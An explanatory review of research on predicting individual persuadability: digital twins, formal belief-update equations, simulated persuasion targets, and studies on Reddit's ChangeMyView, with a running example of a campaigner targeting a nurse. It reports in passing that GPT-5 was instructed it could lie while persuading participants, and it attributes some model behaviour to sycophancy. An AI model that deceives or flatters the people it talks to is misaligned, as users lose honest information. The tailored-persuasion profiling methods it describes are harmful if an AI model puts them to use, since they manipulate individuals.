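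The most valuable data in a chat history for predicting persuasion may be the user's reactions to the assistant's reasons, which these studies did not look for. Users ask for advice, hear the assistant's reasons and then agree, object or change the subject. A company with years of such exchanges has many examples of one person responding to arguments, although the person rarely states how strongly they believed something before and after.

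### Reactions to earlier messages

A person's past reactions to arguments are the most direct data, because they are examples of what the campaigner wants to predict. A model that has them does not need to infer personality from likes and then a response from personality. Such data are scarce because someone has to ask for the person's belief both before and after the argument, which rarely happens in ordinary life. Even then, the difference between the two answers is only a belief change, not the individual effect. Weaker evidence, mainly ratings and likes, is plentiful.

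*Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness Using Large Language Model-Based Digital Twins* (Han, Devkota and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from 301 smokers aged 18 to 30 who were trying to quit or intended to within a month. Each smoker rated ten short messages from a set of 124. Some messages suggested ways to distract oneself from a craving, and others encouraged the smoker to notice the craving and let it pass. The smokers rated each message's content, how much it would help them cope with an urge, and how much it would help them quit, all on five-point scales.

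The researchers gave language models a smoker's personal details and seven of the smoker's ratings, and asked them to predict the other three. The best of these "twins" predicted the exact rating on the five-point scale 49% of the time for content, 45% for coping and 49% for quitting. When the five points were merged into negative, neutral and positive, they were right 75%, 66% and 70% of the time. Models that weren't given the seven ratings predicted the exact rating at most 39% of the time. The twins' highest Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement after correcting for chance, was 0.30.

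The past ratings clearly helped, but the reason is unclear. Some people rate nearly everything "very helpful". If a smoker gave that rating to six of the first seven messages, a rule that repeats his usual rating would probably do well on the last three without using their content. Han and colleagues did not test such a rule, and their statistical baselines used only personal characteristics such as age and cigarettes per day. The twins may have learned what kind of message each smoker likes, which would help someone choose between two messages for the same person, or only how generously each smoker rates, which would not.

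The smokers rated how helpful a message *would be*, and nobody checked whether it changed their beliefs about smoking or whether they smoked less. A smoker can rate a message highly because he already agrees with it. Han and colleagues cite a review linking such ratings to later changes in beliefs and intentions, but they also caution that the ratings may not capture the effect on behaviour. O'Keefe found in a 2018 review that ratings of this kind are a poor guide to which of two messages persuades more people.

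### Likes and dislikes on unseen posts

In a larger study, *LLM Agents Predict Social Media Reactions but Do Not Outperform Text Classifiers*, Bojic, Felfernig and colleagues (2026) had 1,511 people in Serbia each react to 56 posts by liking, disliking, commenting, sharing or doing nothing, which gave about 84,600 reactions. The researchers used a survey to write a description of each participant, including details such as age, region, politics and trust in institutions, and had 27 language models react as that participant would.

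The models matched the participants' reactions 70.7% of the time. How good that is depends on how common each of the five possible reactions was. A second test therefore offered only "like" or "dislike" and used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is an ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables. The language models scored 0.29, compared with 0.36 for a conventional text classifier.

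The classifier is a much simpler program. It counts the words in the participant's description and in the post, gives more weight to words that are rare elsewhere, and learns which words tend to go with a like. On posts it had not seen, it predicted individuals' reactions better than GPT-5.2, the best of the language models. Bojic and colleagues conclude that the useful information was in the words themselves and that using it did not require anything like role-play.

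The comparison was not quite even, because the classifier had learned from recorded reactions and the language models had no training on the task. A simple classifier may serve the campaigner better than a twin if he has thousands of recorded reactions, but without any he can use only the twin.

More detailed descriptions of the participants barely improved the language models' predictions, while the choice of model changed accuracy by 13 percentage points. According to the project's website, *Can you out-predict the AI?*, accuracy was 67.9% on positively worded posts and 54.8% on negative ones. The study did not test whether any post changed what a participant believed, and people often like a post because it repeats what they already think.

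### How many past reactions are enough

Even if the campaigner could obtain real before-and-after records for the nurse, he could learn little about her general persuadability from just one, because a single reaction also depends on the argument, her mood and how carefully she marked her position on the scale. Averaging several reactions would reduce these influences.

Reliability is the share of the differences between people's scores that comes from lasting differences between the people. If many people each react to two different arguments, the correlation across people between the two sets of reactions estimates the reliability of a single reaction. Call it r. The Spearman-Brown formula, which two psychologists published independently in 1910, then gives the reliability R of an average of k reactions:

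R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The reasoning behind it is short. With r = 0.2, lasting differences account for 0.2 of the variance in single reactions and everything else for 0.8. Averaging 16 reactions leaves the lasting part at 0.2 but divides the rest by 16, which makes it 0.05. The lasting share is now 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.05), or 0.8. To find the number of reactions for a chosen reliability, the formula can be turned round:

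k = R × (1 − r) / (r × (1 − R))

| Reliability of one reaction | Reactions needed for 0.5 | Reactions needed for 0.8 | Reactions needed for 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 16 | 36 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 36 | 81 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 76 | 171 |

Researchers often treat a reliability of 0.8 as good enough for comparing people. The lower rows seem more realistic for arguments than the top one, because most belief changes are small or zero and people's answers fluctuate anyway. With seven past reactions, the number Han and colleagues used, reliability would be 0.64 in the top row and only 0.27 in the bottom row.

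The formula also assumes that the person's persuadability is the only thing the reactions have in common. Sixteen arguments for a basic income would violate this assumption, because the nurse's reactions to all of them would partly reflect her view of that policy.

Knowing the nurse's general persuadability only helps the campaigner decide whether she is worth his time. To choose between the paperwork and the child poverty argument, he needs a separate set of her reactions to each *kind* of argument. When two averages are correlated, the difference between them is less reliable than the averages themselves. If each has a reliability of 0.8 and they correlate at 0.6 across people, the difference has a reliability of (0.8 − 0.6) / (1 − 0.6), or 0.5. So even with 32 well-measured reactions in the most favourable row, he would still be rather uncertain which argument to use. No campaigner will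 question a voter that often, but an assistant that someone talks to every day could accumulate this many exchanges within months.

### How quickly a profile ages

Some of the information in a profile stays accurate for decades. In 2000, Roberts and DelVecchio combined 152 long-term studies and found that personality scores taken about seven years apart correlated at 0.54 for people of student age, 0.64 around age 30 and 0.74 between 50 and 70. In 2020, Kiley and Vaisey analysed repeated surveys of the same Americans and found that most attitudes also moved around a stable level and seldom changed permanently.

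An old profile is therefore less accurate but still useful. If a firm's estimate of a trait correlated at 0.5 with the trait among volunteers of the nurse's generation when the firm made it, and the trait correlates at 0.7 with its level seven years earlier, the old estimate should still correlate at about 0.35 with the trait today. The nurse's job, income, health and current worries can change much faster than her traits.

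The decline is probably steepest in the first weeks, judging by the 1.6 percentage points of accuracy that Park and colleagues' survey-based twins lost within two weeks.

Records of reactions to arguments may also become outdated because the person has now heard the argument. If the nurse accepted the point about paperwork last year, hearing it again may change her view less. Nobody seems to have measured how fast predictions of this kind lose their accuracy. Some of the research data is old too. Both Di Cursi and colleagues and Matz and colleagues used Facebook profiles from the myPersonality project, which stopped collecting data in 2012.

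### Who holds the data

Social media platforms have users' likes and viewing histories. Outside researchers used to collect them through apps, but Facebook restricted this access after the consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained the data of millions of users for political work. Public profiles remain open to anyone, and *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) recommends that AI companies stop their public products from using them to profile people. Data brokers, which buy and combine personal records, can add purchases, addresses and, in the United States, voter registration, but they are unlikely to know how anyone responded to an argument.

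AI companies hold the chat logs, but sometimes others do too. Zaman and Garimella list researchers, public datasets, court-ordered archives and advertising among the places where such logs end up, usually with the names removed.

Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026), in *Synthetic Personalities*, tested whether the kind of data ordinary companies have, such as customer records and repeated surveys, is good enough to build digital twins. They used a German household survey that was not designed for this purpose. For 500 people and 183 held-out questions, the best distance accuracy was 0.788 and the best correlation across people was 0.59. That correlation is three times the one in the Columbia mega-study, probably because the held-out questions came from the same survey as the answers used to build the twins. Twins were more accurate when built from a plain list of past answers than from a written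 summary of the person. The result may not carry over to the average firm, because a shop's loyalty-card data has much less in common with a political question than answers from the same survey do.

### What the companies claim

Several startups now sell predictions of human behaviour. *Startups Target the Tricky Task of Making AI Seem More Human* (Renbarger, 2026) reports that Simile spent seven months training its model on recorded conversations, business meetings and published experiments. Aaru uses public and proprietary data, mostly customer service calls and other recorded conversations. It offers a substitute for market research, which mainly requires correct predictions about groups.

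There appears to be no public, independent test of how well either company's product predicts a named individual. Simile's founders helped produce the interview study behind the company. The Columbia mega-study was independent, but it used different records and a different model, so it neither confirms nor refutes Simile's results.

In November 2026, the New York startup millionways released Thorsten-4, a model that builds profiles from interviews, emails and calls. The company says the model predicts behaviour with 90% accuracy, and that it checked the results against psychological tests and what participants later did. But the 90% figure means little without knowing which behaviour the model predicted and how often guessing the most common answer would have been right. As MoveTheNeedle.news points out, a convincing test would define the behaviour in advance, use new people and publish the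 errors.

The academic results are easier to check because Toubia and colleagues published their data and Han and colleagues published their code. These results provide good evidence that opinions can be predicted with moderate accuracy, but claims of high accuracy in predicting an individual's future behaviour still rest mostly on marketing.

### Data-protection law

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, such as their preferences, interests and behaviour. A twin of a named person fits this definition. Whoever builds one needs a legal basis, such as the person's consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own. People can object to profiling for direct marketing, and the company must then stop. Data on political opinions, religious beliefs and health receive stronger protection,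 and using them usually requires explicit consent or another specific exception.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone, but only if they have legal or similarly serious effects, such as refusing somebody a loan. Choosing which argument for a basic income to show the nurse probably would not have such an effect.

It is less clear how far the law covers inferences about a person. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that information which indirectly reveals a sensitive fact also falls under the GDPR's stricter rules for sensitive data. Zaman and Garimella, following the legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt, therefore go somewhat too far in arguing that the GDPR protects the data people hand over but offers almost no protection for what a model infers from it. In practice, though, people can hardly object to inferences they don't know about.

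Removing names creates another difficulty, because the GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data. Zaman and Garimella's results are evidence that someone can use cleaned chat logs to profile a user, and tailor arguments to him, without knowing his name. The two researchers take the results as proof that such logs are not anonymous, but guessing that a user is a young man in India does not identify him among hundreds of millions.

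Since October 2025, political campaigns in the EU may use personal data to target online political ads only if they collected the data directly from the person and have explicit consent for this use. They may not target these ads using profiling based on sensitive data, such as political opinions, even with consent. In the United States, the rules vary by state. California counts inferences about a person's preferences, psychology and attitudes as personal information, and residents can ask a business to disclose them.

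The EU's AI Act, which also bans some manipulative AI, prohibits employers from using AI to read workers' emotions from their tone of voice, except for medical or safety reasons. According to MoveTheNeedle.news, the European Commission's guidelines allow employers to do this from text alone. Under that rule, a firm could therefore be free to analyse the transcript of a call for emotion but not the recording, although the GDPR would still apply to both.

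## How models represent a change of belief

Predicting how a person will respond to an argument requires both data about the person and a rule for how arguments change beliefs. In an ordinary digital twin, that rule is hidden inside the language model. Psychologists and computer scientists have also written such rules as equations, which show exactly what a campaigner would need to know about the nurse.

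### From hearing an argument to reporting a belief

Suppose the nurse hears that a basic income would cut paperwork, and her rating goes from 40 to 48. For that to happen, she has to pay attention, understand the claim, decide whether to believe it, work out what it means for a basic income, combine it with what she already thought and turn the result into a number. In the 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire pointed out that a message persuades someone only if every stage in a sequence like this succeeds. If each of the six steps succeeds 80% of the time, all six succeed about 26% of the time.

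Most formal models calculate only how a prior belief and an argument of a given strength combine to produce a new belief.

### Adding up evidence

Bayesian updating treats a belief as a probability and an argument as evidence. It is simplest in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

log-odds after = log-odds before + ln(likelihood ratio)

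The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Say the nurse thinks there is a 40% chance that a basic income would do more good than harm. Her log-odds are ln(0.4 / 0.6), or −0.41. The campaigner tells her about a trial in which paperwork fell. She thinks such a result would have a 60% chance if the policy were good and a 40% chance if it were not, so the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and its logarithm is 0.41. Her new log-odds are 0, which means 50%. If a colleague who starts at 90% judges the evidence in the same way, he ends at 93%. Her estimate rises by 10 points and his by 3, although neither is more stubborn.

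Trust in the source changes the likelihood ratio. Suppose the nurse thinks there is a 50% chance that the campaigner would have found a favourable trial to mention whether or not the policy was good. She would then put the probability of hearing about one at 0.8 if the policy were good and 0.7 if it were not. The ratio falls to 1.14, and her belief that the policy is good rises only to 43%.

Real people give evidence more or less weight than this calculation implies. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, therefore added two adjustable settings. One, anchoring, multiplies the log-odds of the person's initial opinion. The other, uptake, controls how much each new argument counts:

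log-odds after = anchoring × log-odds before + sum of ± ln(1 + uptake × strength of argument)

The sign is positive for arguments in favour and negative for arguments against. An argument in favour with strength 0.8 adds 0.34 to the log-odds if the uptake is 0.5, and 0.08 if it is 0.1.

Yang and colleagues tested this rule on 2,495 records of people who privately stated their opinion before and after online group discussions. The rule was most accurate for participants who moved in the direction of the arguments they received. The improvement was smaller across all participants, because many did not move or moved for reasons that the arguments did not explain. The result for all participants is the relevant one for prediction, since nobody knows in advance who will follow the arguments.

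Tang, Vasileiou and Yeoh (2025) propose finding the settings for one person by learning about them during the conversation. Their system gives a probability to each of several possible models of the user and revises these probabilities as the two sides exchange arguments. It also includes a curve from prospect theory, a theory of decisions under risk, to account for how people distort probabilities.

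### Averaging, and the order of arguments

Norman Anderson, an American psychologist, developed a different rule from the 1960s onwards, which he called information integration. In its best-known form, the new belief is a weighted average of the old belief and the position that the argument supports:

new belief = (weight of old belief × old belief + weight of argument × position of argument) / (sum of the weights)

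If the nurse's opinion of 40 has a weight of 4 and the paperwork argument has a position of 80 and a weight of 1, her new opinion is (4 × 40 + 1 × 80) / 5, or 48. The argument's weight depends partly on how much she trusts the source and how relevant she finds the point.

Averaging and adding give different predictions for people who already agree. If an enthusiast at 90 hears a lukewarm argument with a position of 70, Anderson's averaging rule with the same weights lowers him to 86. Under that rule, a campaigner could weaken his strongest supporters' belief by giving them a weak argument. In the Bayesian model, any evidence in favour raises their belief.

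One observed change is not enough to determine the weights. The nurse's move from 40 to 48 also fits an argument with a position of 56 and the same weight as her old opinion. If she had started at 60, the first version would have moved her up to 64 and the second down to 58. A researcher would need her reactions to several arguments to tell the two apart.

Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model in 1992 to explain why the order of arguments matters. In the version for judging whether a claim is true, belief runs from 0 to 1 and each piece of evidence has a strength between −1 and 1. People adjust their current belief one step at a time:

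- After favourable evidence: new belief = old belief + β × (1 − old belief) × strength
- After unfavourable evidence: new belief = old belief + α × old belief × strength

Here β and α are the person's sensitivity to favourable and unfavourable evidence. In this example, an argument for a basic income has a strength of 0.2, an argument against it has a strength of −0.2, and both sensitivities are 1. If the nurse starts at 0.40 and hears the favourable argument first, her belief rises to 0.52 and then falls to 0.416. In the opposite order, it falls to 0.32 and then rises to 0.456. The later argument has more influence, which psychologists call a recency effect.

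The model predicts recency, meaning that the last items count most, when people state a belief after each piece of evidence. When they hear a short series of simple items and answer only at the end, it predicts that the first items will count most. When a researcher asks for the belief can therefore change which argument seems to work best.

The models also make different predictions about whose belief a counterargument will change most. In Hogarth and Einhorn's model, it is people with the strongest beliefs, because the adjustment is proportional to the old belief, while in the Bayesian model it is people near 50%. Neither prediction matches the experiments Alexander Coppock published in 2023, in which people's beliefs changed by about the same amount wherever they started.

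### Related beliefs

None of these rules includes the nurse's other beliefs. Less paperwork is a reason for her to support a basic income if she sees paperwork as waste, but a reason to oppose one if she thinks paperwork prevents fraud. A Bayesian network can represent this because it links several beliefs, so that a change in one changes the probability of the others. Jern, Chang and Kemp used such networks in 2014 to show that two people can see the same evidence and change their beliefs in opposite directions without either reasoning badly.

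| Model | What an argument does | What the model needs to know about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian updating | Adds to the log-odds | Prior belief, how they interpret the evidence, trust in the source |
| Anderson's weighted average | Pulls the belief towards a position | Prior belief and its weight, where they place the argument and how much weight they give it |
| Hogarth and Einhorn's step-by-step adjustment | Moves the current belief up or down | Current belief, sensitivity to evidence for and against, what they have already heard |
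| Bayesian network | Changes related beliefs, and through them the main one | All the relevant beliefs and how strongly the person connects them |

A survey can measure prior belief with one question, but the other quantities are much harder to get.

### Resistance and backfire

People sometimes change their beliefs without receiving any evidence. *Us vs Them* (Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini, 2026) describes an experiment with 12,960 Americans that drew attention to an economic or a cultural conflict without giving any news about it. Disagreement on a range of political issues rose by 8 to 35%. People seem to have moved towards the stereotypical views of whichever group the conflict brought to mind, and some crossed from the conservative to the progressive side or the reverse. A model that counts only evidence would predict no change. To predict this one, it would also have to include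 which groups a person belongs to and which of them she is thinking about.

People can also reject an argument because of what they think of its source. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, draw on conversations from a 2024 experiment in which a chatbot tried to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive, and one told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." In the Bayesian model, such a person would assign a likelihood ratio close to 1 to anything the chatbot said. Wardle and colleagues note that most experiments do not measure what people think of the AI beforehand, so a model fitted to those experiments cannot take these views into account. The transcripts do not show how much difference these views made.

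A stronger form of resistance is backfire, where an argument pushes someone further the other way. Nyhan and Reifler reported in 2010 that corrections of false claims had this effect on some strongly committed people. Later studies mostly failed to find it, including one by Wood and Porter that covered 52 issues and more than 10,000 people. But the researchers chose the issues in those studies, and the participants may not have cared enough about them to show the effect.

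In *Confronting Core Issues* (Velez and Liu, 2024), each participant named a political issue they cared deeply about and their position on it, and GPT-3 wrote arguments about that position. In the first experiment, with 1,782 people, average certainty was 97 out of 100 before anyone read an argument. Participants who saw four opposing arguments disparaged them in about 25% of their comments, compared with 9% among those who saw supporting arguments. Their positions still did not harden, so a scornful reply does not necessarily mean that someone will hold their position more strongly. In a second experiment, opposing arguments made people slightly less certain.

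The third experiment used a full paragraph of passionate but civil disagreement. Participants who read it agreed with their own position 0.51 points less, on a seven-point scale, than those who read an unrelated text. Velez and Liu found backfire only when they had the model attack the position in hostile, emotional language. People then became somewhat more willing to defend their position in public and make sacrifices for it.

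That fourth experiment changed both the tone of the arguments and how attitudes were measured, the latter because most people were already at the top of the old scales. A fifth experiment therefore compared civil and hostile arguments using the new measures. Hostile arguments made people more willing to make sacrifices for their position but not measurably more willing to defend it. Civil arguments made them less willing to defend it.

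A model should therefore not predict by default that people will harden their views when someone politely contradicts them, even on the issues they care about most. But these results are averages, and a few people in the experiments with civil disagreement may have hardened their views while others softened theirs.

### Following beliefs through a conversation

Most persuasion studies measure a participant's belief once before the persuasion attempt and once after. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) measured it after every message. In their system, PersuasionTrace, an American participant rates their belief in a claim from 0 to 100 and then discusses it with GPT-5, which argues for the claim if the rating is 50 or below and against it otherwise. GPT-5's instructions allowed it to lie. Most conversations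 lasted four turns.

The researchers analysed 255 conversations, each with a different person. In 106 of them, participants discussed a decision of their own, such as whether to leave a job, and in 24 they could speak instead of typing. GPT-5 changed beliefs more in these two groups, and in a standard group of 32, than in a control group of only nine people, who discussed an unrelated topic.

Moore and colleagues looked for patterns over time in 84 conversations about the claim that social media are making people stupid. A clustering method sorted the participants into two groups. The 44 people in one group barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side on average. The other 40 ended about 44 points closer. They shifted a lot in the first turns, then drifted partly back and settled.

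These groups are not necessarily two kinds of people. The researchers set the method to find two clusters, so it would have split the participants in two regardless of the data, and they note that the split mostly reflects how far people moved overall. Each person had only one conversation, which is too little to show who is hard to persuade in general. Asking for a number after every message can also affect the answers, as Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts and Moore and colleagues acknowledge.

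### A simulated target with a network of beliefs

A simulated target is a model that plays the person being persuaded in a test conversation. Researchers usually just instruct a language model to play this role. Moore and colleagues instead built a target that stores its beliefs in a Bayesian network and uses language models to read and write.

Each of 27 claims had its own network. For each claim, one language model generated four related beliefs and the links between them. The four for a basic income included the beliefs that automation will soon make full employment impossible and that paying people without requiring work reduces the labour supply, but none mentioned paperwork. A second model then estimated how likely a randomly selected American adult would be to hold each combination of beliefs. The strength of the links therefore comes from a language model's estimates about Americans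 in general, not from any participant.

The simulated target processes each message in three steps. First, a language model splits the message into at most five claims. For each claim, the model records which beliefs it concerns, how relevant it is to them, and whether it helps the persuader. The model also scores how much the claim relies on logic, emotion or the speaker's authority.

Second, the program updates the network. For each claim and each belief it concerns, it calculates:

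- f = (φ / 3) × r
- v = 2 × (p − 0.5)
- likelihood ratio = 1 + f × v if v is positive, 1 / (1 + f × |v|) if v is negative, and 1 if v is zero

Here r is the claim's relevance to the belief, from 0 to 1, and p is how far the claim supports the persuader's side, from 0 (fully against) to 1 (fully for). The force φ is larger when the claim uses a style the target is susceptible to. The program multiplies the probability of every combination in which the belief is true by the likelihood ratio, then rescales all the probabilities so they add to 1. If a claim links two beliefs ("if A, then B"), the change applies only to combinations in which A is true.

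Third, a language model receives the updated beliefs and writes a reply to match. It does not decide how far the beliefs move.

Suppose a simulated nurse is susceptible only to logic, and her belief that a basic income is a good idea starts at 0.40. The paperwork claim scores 0.9 for logic, 0.8 for relevance and 0.9 for support. If φ is the sum of the style scores, each multiplied by the target's susceptibility to that style, then φ is 0.9, f is 0.24 and v is 0.8. The likelihood ratio is 1.19, and her belief rises to 0.44. If she is instead susceptible only to emotion and the claim scores 0.1 for emotion, her belief rises to 0.405.

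An argument has less influence when it acts through a related belief. Suppose she thinks there is a 0.5 probability that full employment is ending, and would support a basic income with a probability of 0.6 if she thought it was and 0.2 if she thought it was not. A claim about automation with the same likelihood ratio of 1.19 raises her belief that full employment is ending from 0.50 to 0.54, but her support for a basic income only from 0.40 to about 0.42.

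The equations leave out two things that Moore and colleagues observed in people. First, they don't allow a belief to drift back while the persuader keeps arguing for the same side. Second, an appeal to authority in the equations can only help the persuader or have no effect, whereas in the human conversations, messages with more such appeals were associated with less persuasion. That association came from only 32 people, but the researchers found it again in 750 debates from an earlier study.

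### How the simulated target performed

In the main test, GPT-5.4 read conversations together with the reported beliefs and rated how human the target seemed on a scale from 0 to 100. The network-based target scored 81.3 and real people scored 80.0, a difference well within chance. An ordinary prompted model scored 64.7, and one also given the list of related beliefs scored 64.2, so the improvement came from the update procedure, not the list.

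GPT-5.4's scores for humanlikeness may not reflect what people are actually like, and Moore and colleagues do not report checking them against human judges' scores. The sample size is also unclear, since they describe 50 human conversations from a group they list elsewhere as having 32.

A second test came closer to predicting individuals. The 84 people who discussed social media had also rated the related beliefs before and after the conversation. The researchers gave each simulated target a real participant's starting beliefs, simulated the conversation, and compared the result with that of a real person whose beliefs had started in the same low, middle or high ranges. They calculated the error from the final belief in the main claim, the final related beliefs, and the changes in the related beliefs.

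| Prediction | Average error (scale from 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Network-based target | 0.1429 |
| Prompted model with the list of related beliefs | 0.1450 |
| Ordinary prompted model | 0.1454 |
| Outcomes of real people with similar starting beliefs | 0.1507 |

The network-based target had a large advantage in seeming human, but it was only slightly more accurate than the ordinary model. The difference was 0.0025, a quarter of a point on a 100-point scale, and Moore and colleagues rightly call this a pilot result. All three simulations were about as accurate as using the outcomes of other people who had started with similar beliefs. Moore and colleagues do not report how accurate a prediction of no change would have been. It would have been poor for the main claim, because participants moved by about 23 points on average, but related beliefs make up two thirds of the score and may have moved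 much less.

### Which persuader looks best

When researchers compare persuaders by testing them on a simulated target, the choice of target matters a great deal. Moore and colleagues tested five language models and a deliberately useless persuader that only repeated "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the claim. Each persuader had 405 conversations with each type of target.

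The useless persuader ranked second of six with the ordinary prompted target and first with the prompted target that was given the related beliefs. It ranked last only with the network-based target. Gemini 3.1 Pro also looked much less persuasive with the network-based target than with the other two.

The prompted targets could fail in extreme ways. In one conversation about whether governments should have the right to censor the internet, the ordinary target started at 0.03 and stayed there when GPT-5 argued with it, but rose to 0.92 when the useless persuader repeated its sentence. A persuader trained against such a target could learn to repeat itself and then fail with real people.

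The network-based target's resistance to repetition is partly built in, because a bare assertion scores low for logic, emotion and authority and so has little effect in the equations. This resistance is still an improvement, but it does not show that the target ranks the five serious persuaders correctly. The researchers would have to test the same persuaders on people to find out, and they have not yet done so.

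### Looking human and predicting one person

Suppose two nurses rate their belief in a claim at 40 and hear the same argument. The first moves to 48 and the second stays at 40. A simulation that moves to 48 would be believable for either nurse, but correct only for the first. Someone judging human-likeness couldn't detect the error, because a person could plausibly respond either way. Swapping the two nurses' simulations could therefore make correct predictions wrong without changing the human-likeness scores.

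The network-based target contains little that could distinguish one nurse from another. In the second test it used each participant's own starting beliefs, but the links between beliefs came from a language model. Moore and colleagues also set the susceptibilities by hand instead of estimating them from participants' behaviour, making each simulated target respond only to logic, only to emotion or only to authority. Wrong values can have a larger effect as a conversation goes on, because each update starts from the result of the last.

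To predict how each of the two nurses would respond, researchers would need to record the same people's beliefs over many conversations, fit the links and susceptibilities to each person, and test the fitted model on arguments that person had not yet heard.

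## Tests against people who did or did not change their minds

A researcher can test a model of belief change, whatever rule it uses, by showing a person an argument, recording whether they change their mind, and checking whether the model predicted it. Studies that run similar tests differ a lot in how much information the model had about the person. In one, the model was given a single post by the person. In others it was given facts such as their age and education, and in another, their answers to more than 500 questions. None of these studies gives a strong result for individuals.

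### How well people predict each other

GPT-4 and human judges were about equally poor at predicting votes on the debate website described earlier. Rescala and colleagues paid American crowdworkers to read a debate and some facts about a person who had voted on it, then predict which side that voter agreed with afterwards. The possible answers were "pro", "con" and "tie". For 751 votes on abortion, gay marriage and the death penalty, the workers were right 39.9% of the time and GPT-4 was right 44.4% of the time, with overlapping margins of error. Random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time.

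Reading the debate seems to have helped GPT-4 very little. It was right 42.8% of the time when it used only the facts about the voter to predict which side they agreed with *before* the debate. Decision trees trained on other voters' demographics and opinions got at least 55% on that question, so the facts contained more information than GPT-4 or the workers used.

These figures probably understate how well people can predict someone's response. The workers were strangers to the voters, and the website's users had often left their profiles incomplete. A husband or close colleague might predict the nurse's reaction much better, but none of the studies in this section asked anyone who knew the target person. The test also scored the side a voter ended up on, which for most people is the side they started on.

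Experience may not help much either. In 2024 Broockman, Kalla and colleagues asked professional campaigners which political messages would persuade the public, and the campaigners did barely better than chance. They were predicting average effects, which should be easier than predicting one person's reaction. People also tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions (the false consensus effect).

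### Winning and losing replies on Reddit

Chen and colleagues used self-reported changes of mind from ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum mentioned earlier. Its users post an opinion with their reasons, invite others to argue against it, and award a mark called a delta to replies that change their view. The researchers took replies that had earned a delta without further discussion and paired each with a random reply to the same post that had earned none, which gave 3,016 pairs. They then gave eight language models the post and one reply at a time, and prompted them to answer as the poster whether the reply had changed the poster's view.

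The models were right between 54% and 59% of the time, with Cohen's kappa ranging from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. These scores were low even though the models may have seen some of the outcomes in training, since the discussions are public and at least ten years old.

The models differed much more in how often they labelled a reply as having changed their view. The table shows this rate for three of them, calculated from the error rates Chen and colleagues report.

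| Model, answering as the poster | Said yes to successful replies | Said yes to unsuccessful replies |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 38% | 27% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 57% | 44% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 84% | 75% |

With balanced pairs, the gap between the two columns equals kappa, so 38% and 27% give a kappa of 0.11. Gemini predicted yes for most replies and GLM for about a third, but the gap was similarly small for both.

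A gap this small is of little use when persuasion is rare. If one reply in twenty changes the poster's mind, GLM would predict success for about 27 out of 100 replies and be right about only two of them.

Combining several models would probably not help much, because they make similar mistakes. Kappa between pairs of models ranged from 0.19 to 0.55, so even the pair that agreed least had higher agreement than any model had with the posters. The older models that Rescala and colleagues tested agreed with each other much less, and combining their predictions of which side voters chose after the debate raised accuracy to 46.9%.

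### What persuades people and what persuades models

Chen and colleagues also compared which features of a reply were associated with success among the posters and among the models. The table gives odds ratios, where a number above 1 means replies with more of the feature succeeded more often and a number below 1 means they succeeded less often.

| Feature of the reply | Posters | Models |
|---|---|---|
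| Length | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| Links to other pages | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Vocabulary that differs from the post's | 1.15 | 0.91 |
| Definitive words, such as "certainly" | 1.07 | 1.01 |
| Lists and other formatting | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| "We" and "our" | 1.03 | 0.90 |

Long replies with links did better with both posters and models. The clearest difference was that replies with new content did better with posters but worse with models. If the nurse posts that a basic income would cost too much, these averages suggest that a reply about paperwork, which she had not mentioned, has a better chance with a real poster than a reply disputing her figures. The reverse is true for a model.

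Chen and colleagues conclude that models respond more than people to formatting, but the two odds ratios are almost the same. The effect was statistically significant only for the models, but the analysis contained eight times as many judgments by models as by posters, which makes small effects easier to detect in the models.

Another of their comparisons is weaker than it looks. The models gave in less often when the original post was long and more often when it used "I" and "my" a lot, while the posters' own decisions had little or no relation to either feature. But each post appears with as many successful replies as unsuccessful ones, which nearly rules out such a relation for the posters, so the design cannot show whether people who write long posts are harder to persuade.

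The researchers had GPT-5.1 label each reply's appeals as logical, emotional or based on credibility, such as personal experience or expert sources. Replies with only an emotional appeal succeeded 42% of the time with the posters and 24% of the time with the models, but there were only about 60 such replies, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Replies that combined all three appeals succeeded more often with the models (66%) than with the posters (57%). Whether the post made a claim about facts, values or policy did not measurably affect how well models and posters agreed.

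A campaigner who used one of these models to choose his arguments would therefore tend to drop emotional ones and stay close to what the nurse had already said.

### Answering as the poster or as an observer

The researchers also repeated the test with the model acting as an impartial observer instead of playing the poster. It had to predict whether the reply had changed the poster's view. The post, the reply and nearly all the wording stayed the same.

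All eight models predicted persuasion less often when answering as an observer than as the poster. Gemini changed the most. As the poster, it predicted that 84% of the successful replies and 75% of the unsuccessful ones would persuade, but as an observer it predicted this for only 24% and 17%. Its two predictions matched for only 41% of the replies. But its total error rate hardly changed (45.6% as the poster and 46.8% as an observer), so the instruction affected how often it predicted persuasion, not how well it distinguished successful replies from unsuccessful ones.

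Chen and colleagues suspect that the cause is sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever they are talking to. A model playing the poster would be more prone to this than one playing an observer, because it receives the argument as if spoken to directly. People, by contrast, usually think that persuasive messages influence others more than themselves, which researchers call the third-person effect.

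Most of the cues the observers used were closer to the posters' cues, though the observers gave even less weight to the length of the reply. Their reluctance to predict persuasion was a mistake in this test, where half the replies had succeeded, but it may be realistic in ordinary life, where most arguments fail.

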